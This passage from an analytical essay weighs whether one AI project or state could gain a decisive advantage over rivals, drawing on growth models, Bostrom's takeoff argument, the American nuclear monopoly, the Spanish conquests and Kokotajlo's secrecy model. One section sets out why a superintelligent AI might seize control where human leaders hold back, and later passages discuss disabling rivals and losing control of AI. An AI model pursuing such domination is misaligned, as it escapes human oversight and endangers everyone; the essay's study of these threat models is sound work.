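This choice can be roughly undone. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78 percent) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 did (about 5 percent). If the other ranges are right, someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI progress reinforces itself in this way should therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance should put it at about 42 percent.

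The top of the range is also a rough guess. Sytsma starts with the six-month doubling time for software, a rate of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, and supposes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, a gain of three times the original rate. He again counts only half of software progress, and assumes that a quarter of the gain survives copying by rivals:

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

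If only a tenth survived copying, the result would be 0.21. The calculation also estimates how fast the leader pulls away, whereas λx in the model multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the gap grows faster in the model than the estimate implies.

The strong version of denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can make a positive λx negative only if λx started below 0.06, which covers 12 percent of the positive range. The low success rate against self-reinforcing technology therefore comes largely from how powerful Sytsma assumed the policy to be. The 92.8 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs. Both figures also depend on the assumption that a country with a fifth of the leader's income can restrict the leader's supplies, which seems realistic only if it controls something the leader cannot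 replace.

Another weak point is that each λ, the strength of the pull towards catching up, stays the same however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma accepts that the leader would escape in fewer cases if the pull grew stronger as the gap widened.

Davidson also leaves out alliances, other countries and trade between the blocs, so the follower always faces the leader alone. A country twice as big as each of three rivals has 40 percent of the four countries' combined output. In a two-bloc model it could pull away from any one of them, but if the three traded and shared their technology, by his reasoning they could outgrow it.

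## When a lead becomes control over rivals

A country that tried to outgrow the rest of the world would need years, and its rivals could interfere the whole time. A leader might instead use its advantage to stop them directly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whether one AI project gets far enough ahead to do that depends on how the gap between projects compares with the length of the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, and none will get an overwhelming lead.

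To judge how large the gap might be, Bostrom dated six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
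| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Some of these gaps depend on definitions. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb runs to the Soviet Union's 1955 test of a two-stage design. Its simpler 1953 device, which got most of its energy from fission, came only nine months after the American test. The table also covers only the nearest follower. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, and China first sent a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union.

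A lead of one to sixty months is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. AI developers' leads so far have been a few months or less, near the bottom of that range. In a takeoff of intermediate speed, the outcome depends on when progress speeds up. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to go from human-level AI to the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival six months behind is still three months short of the turning point when the leader finishes. The leader could use that time to disable its competitors.

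Copying would narrow the gap, but Bostrom doubts that it works better the further behind a follower is. He may be right if followers are like cyclists, who get shelter from the rider in front only by staying close. A follower that falls too far back may lack the knowledge or equipment to use what it copies. The pull towards catching up in the gap equation would then weaken as the gap widened, whereas Sytsma considered a pull that grows stronger. The difference matters because a weakening pull makes large leads much more durable.

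### Why a machine might use an advantage that people would not

A leader with the power to dominate its rivals may not use it. Bostrom lists several reasons why governments and other human organisations tend to hold back, and argues that these reasons need not restrain an AI.

People usually value a second fortune less than the first. A state will not normally stake all its territory on a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. An agent that valued every additional square kilometre equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the chance rose to 11 percent. Many people also refuse to do certain things whatever the payoff, or act as their role requires. They are wary of drastic, irreversible steps because they know revolutions rarely turn out as planned, though a superintelligent AI might predict the result better.

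Conspirators also have to fear one another, because a winning group can keep splitting, as Davidson's trading blocs might. An AI that acted as a single agent would not have this problem, and it would have no disgruntled employees who might sell its secrets.

Finally, the difficulty and bloodshed of conquest help deter leaders from attempting it. A leader that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be far more tempted to do it. This applies to any leader with a large enough advantage, human or machine, so this part of the argument depends least on guesses about what AI systems will want.

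The other reasons assume an AI that seeks ever more resources and acts as one agent. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that copies of a very capable AI might work for many different owners. The copies could then together produce more than all of humanity without giving anyone control over the rest.

### The American nuclear monopoly

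The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949. Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage then. A participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, thought the United States probably could have prevented the Soviet Union from building a bomb but chose not to press its advantage.

For most of those four years, however, the arsenal was small. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the monopoly, gives these figures:

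| Year | American warheads | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Using these bombs would also have been difficult. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 the assembly teams together could prepare two a day, so the whole stockpile would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. Over 303 practice runs, half the bombs would have landed more than three kilometres from the target, too far for a weapon the size of the Hiroshima bomb to be effective.

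A successful bombing campaign might not have won the war either. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1949 study for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff on the likely effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. The study estimated that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight.

Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe. In March 1949 the Western allies had about ten divisions to stop an attack, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and at least 135 more at home. American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some thought it would take only two. This threat to Western Europe gave the Soviet Union a form of deterrence before it had an atomic bomb.

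### Proposals for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the advantage anyway. The mathematician John von Neumann and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In a classified memo to the Navy's General Board in April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons.

After atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific, an official evaluation board proposed in December 1947 that the United States redefine aggression so that its forces could strike an enemy preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs sent the board's report to President Harry Truman with this proposal in brackets and told him that the decision was political.

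Preventive war never became policy. According to Gentile, it conflicted with the ideal that America should not strike first, and nobody could say exactly what would justify it. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he publicly recommended attacking the Soviet Union. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper from the same year, acknowledged that the United States was not prepared even to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements.

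Some of the best-known calls for preventive war came after the first Soviet test had ended the American nuclear monopoly. Anderson spoke out then, as did the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, who called for a willingness to start a war in order to "compel cooperation for peace".

The United States also tried to turn its lead into a shared system of control. Under the Baruch plan of 1946, it would have given up its monopoly to an international agency in charge of uranium mining and nuclear technology. No great power could have used its United Nations veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies would have been easily outvoted.

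### How spies shortened the monopoly

*The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that American experts had expected the first Soviet bomb in 1952 at the earliest, and probably later. A leader that overestimates how long its lead will last has less reason to act before the lead ends.

Part of the error was due to espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the American design with its main dimensions, and explained how to set off a bomb by crushing its core with conventional explosives. Historians identified a fourth Soviet spy there, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

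Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme are broadly similar. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper report, quotes the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission as putting Fuchs's contribution at one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising the work of the historian David Holloway, gives a looser range of months to years. Nobody can check these estimates, because they depend on judgements about what Soviet scientists would have done without help.

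One or two more years of nuclear monopoly would have been worth much more to the United States than the first two, because its arsenal grew from 13 warheads in 1947 to about 300 in 1950 and more than 400 in 1951. Without Soviet spies, it might still have been the only nuclear power when it could have destroyed most large Soviet cities.

### Too small, too short or unused

The American nuclear lead was too small to be decisive until about 1948, and the monopoly ended in 1949, just as it was becoming formidable. It is harder to judge whether the United States would have used a longer monopoly. Its leaders rejected a war that would have been long and bloody, and in which they would probably have lost Western Europe, at least for a time. Their decision is weak evidence of what a government would do if it could win quickly and with few losses.

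The American lead in warheads grew after the nuclear monopoly ended. In 1951 the United States had over 400 more warheads than the Soviet Union, which had about 25. Yet control had become less realistic, because even a few Soviet bombs on American or allied cities would have done terrible damage. A follower that wants only to prevent conquest can do so without catching up, if it has enough weapons to make the damage from a war unacceptable to the leader.

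The American nuclear monopoly did influence Soviet behaviour. Stalin gave up on occupying part of Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the Black Sea straits. When he cut the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, his forces left the air routes open, and after eleven months he accepted defeat. He privately feared that if the Soviet bomb had taken another year or so, the United States might have launched a nuclear attack.

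But Stalin also tightened his hold on Eastern Europe and refused to look weak in negotiations. Holloway concluded that the American nuclear monopoly probably made the Soviet Union both more careful about using force and less willing to compromise. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* agrees, but acknowledges little direct evidence that the American arsenal affected Soviet decisions during the Berlin crisis. At most, being the only nuclear power for four years gave the United States some influence at the edges of Soviet power.

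### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Two Spanish expeditions are the usual examples of a small group using better technology to take control of an empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, and a year later he entered the Inca capital, Cusco.

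| | Mexico | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Steel swords and armour, 16 horses, a few guns; later 13 ships on the lake around the capital | Steel swords and armour, 62 horsemen, a few guns |
| Disease | Smallpox killed much of the capital's population in 1520, including the new emperor | An epidemic may have killed the previous ruler, whose death led to a civil war |
| Local allies | Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others, most of the army that took the capital | Supporters of Atahualpa's defeated brother, and peoples whom the Incas had recently conquered |
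| Captured ruler | Moctezuma; gave Cortés influence for some months, until the city revolted | Atahualpa; paralysed the army and brought a huge ransom |

Cortés and Pizarro both received reinforcements during their conquests. In 1520 Cortés defeated a rival Spanish expedition of about 900 men that had come to arrest him, and most of them joined him. Pizarro received more men and horses after capturing Atahualpa. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, one commenter calls these conquests a clear case of decisive strategic advantage because a few hundred men won twice without reinforcements from Europe, but the claim about reinforcements is wrong.

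The best evidence for the importance of weapons comes from battles. On the day of Atahualpa's capture, Pizarro's men killed thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants without losing anyone. In 1536 an Inca army of tens of thousands besieged Cusco for ten months, and fewer than 200 Spaniards held the city with their local allies. Steel armour stopped most stones and arrows, and foot soldiers in open country had no effective defence against horses.

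But the same weapons did not save Cortés in June 1520, when the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out and killed several hundred of his men in one night. He returned with a much larger allied army after smallpox had weakened the city.

Historians weigh the causes of the Spanish conquest differently. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), counts weapons and horses among the main causes, along with disease, ships, writing and political organisation. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives most weight to disease and to divisions among the native peoples.

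Spain's failures elsewhere support Restall's view. The Mapuche in southern Chile had no emperor to capture and no capital to occupy. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553, learned to fight on horseback, and in 1641 got Spain to recognise a border. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Spanish technology worked best against centralised empires with many resentful subjects, where the Spanish could replace the rulers.

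Kokotajlo thinks the comparison between the Spanish conquests and an AI takeover holds even though the Spanish relied on local allies, because an AI might also advise one side in a war between human factions. This is a fair reply, since a reputation for winning battles helped the Spanish attract allies. But it does not address disease, which also helped them. Disease had nothing to do with skill or knowledge, and an AI could not count on it.

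A larger weakness of the comparison with a race between modern rivals is that the peoples of Europe and the Americas had been almost completely separate for more than 10,000 years, so neither empire had ever seen a horse or a steel sword. Competitors that are months apart, hire each other's staff and study each other's products are unlikely to surprise each other as much.

### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

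In 2019 Kokotajlo tried to show that one AI project could come to dominate even if progress were gradual and shared by many. He put the chance of this at 30 percent or more, assuming that AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was during the industrial revolution.

He started with warfare and borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about nine times in ten. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. A single warship of a new type could often defeat a whole fleet of the old one, and the same is true of aircraft. If progress were 10 times as fast, a 30-year advantage would take three years to build, and if it were 100 times as fast, about four months.

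A military lead of 30 years would plausibly win battles, but it is less likely to give control over a rival. A modern army sent back 30 years in time would soon need spare parts that no factory could make. The United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in military technology, but after twenty years it left Afghanistan and the Taliban took power.

Kokotajlo uses a model to explain how one project could get so far ahead. In it, each project can publish its innovations or keep them secret, and all projects can use whatever anyone publishes. The project with the most secrets is ahead even if it produces only a small part of the world's progress.

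The model also shows how much his later correction matters, that a lead in ideas is not a lead in time. Suppose that the world produces 100 ideas a year, and that one project produces 10 of them and keeps them all secret for three years. It then has 30 ideas that nobody else has. The others produce 90 a year, so they need four months to produce as many. If everyone works ten times as fast, the project has 300 secret ideas, but the others produce 900 a year and still need four months. In general, a project that produces a fraction f of all ideas and hoards them for T years gets a lead of

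T × f / (1 − f)

The pace of progress cancels out. The table shows how much of the world's progress a project would have to produce, according to this formula, to reach Kokotajlo's two thresholds.

| Years of secrecy | Share needed for a 4-month lead (progress 100 times as fast) | Share needed for a 3-year lead (progress 10 times as fast) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 38% |

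When progress is 10 times as fast, the argument fails unless one project does a large part of the world's research. Kokotajlo came to think that when many projects share in progress, that sharing makes any one of them unlikely to dominate.

At 100 times the old pace of progress, much of the argument still holds, because a few months would bring what used to take decades. The project would still have to keep its secrets and give up most of its potential sales while its competitors grew rich from theirs. A government could do this more easily than a company, because it can fund a secret project by taxing businesses that sell their products.

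A company's starting size is a further obstacle. In a contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive, which is more than 13 doublings, to outcompete the rest of the world. Another reader replies that a project might need to overpower only the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano answers that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to fall victim to it.

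### What stands in a leader's way

Weaker rivals can combine against a leader, as Napoleon's enemies did in 1813. Kokotajlo thinks coalitions to share AI research would be harder to form than trade alliances, because progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He may be underrating the importance of chips and money, which allies can pool more easily. He also notes that a successful coalition could itself become the dominant project.

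Faster progress would weaken coalitions, because governments would still negotiate at human speed. An alliance that takes a year to arrange loses little ground if the leader's strength doubles every ten years. If it doubles every three months, the leader will be 16 times as strong by the time the allies sign. Countries that expect a rival to pull ahead can avoid this by making their agreements early.

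Nuclear deterrence would probably hold up better. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligent AI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if the leap in capability were extremely rapid and could also undermine other countries' nuclear weapons. The second condition would be hard to meet. If a rival has 500 warheads and a first strike destroys 99 percent of them, five remain, enough to destroy five cities. The attacker would have to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers almost perfectly, or intercept nearly everything they fired. Better software might help with the search, but the attacker would also need sensors, interceptors and weapons, which take time to build. Rapid progress in research alone would therefore weaken deterrence much less than rapid progress in manufacturing.

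Rivals can also sabotage the leader before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman expect that a state facing the loss of its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, hoping the war would stay limited. A leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The threat of such attacks might deter every state from seeking dominance, an idea known as mutual assured AI malfunction.

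Past sabotage has had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. An attack on data centres might delay a rival by only a few months, though that could be enough to decide a close race.

A very fast takeoff would make it harder for rivals to sabotage the leader, because they would have to notice the danger, agree on what it meant and strike within weeks. But fear of being too late might make them strike earlier, on weaker evidence. The leader can use sabotage too, and a few months of far better cyberattack capabilities might be enough to hold back every rival's research.

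A leader also depends on others. American bombers needed British bases, Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, and today's chipmakers need ASML's machines. Dependencies like these would outlast a burst of progress in software and weaken only once the leader's robots could build most of what it imports.

Even a leader that overcame its rivals might not end up in control. Katzke and Futerman argue that developers would be most likely to lose control of an AI during the same sudden leap that would make it decisive against rivals. If developers kept control, whoever commanded the system could probably command their own country too.

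Katzke and Futerman therefore think that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. The Baruch plan faced the same difficulty, because it required Stalin to trust an agency that his opponents could control. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about AI because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI, so each side could check that the other was keeping its promise. This expectation is doubtful if developers reach superintelligence by improving the systems they already sell.
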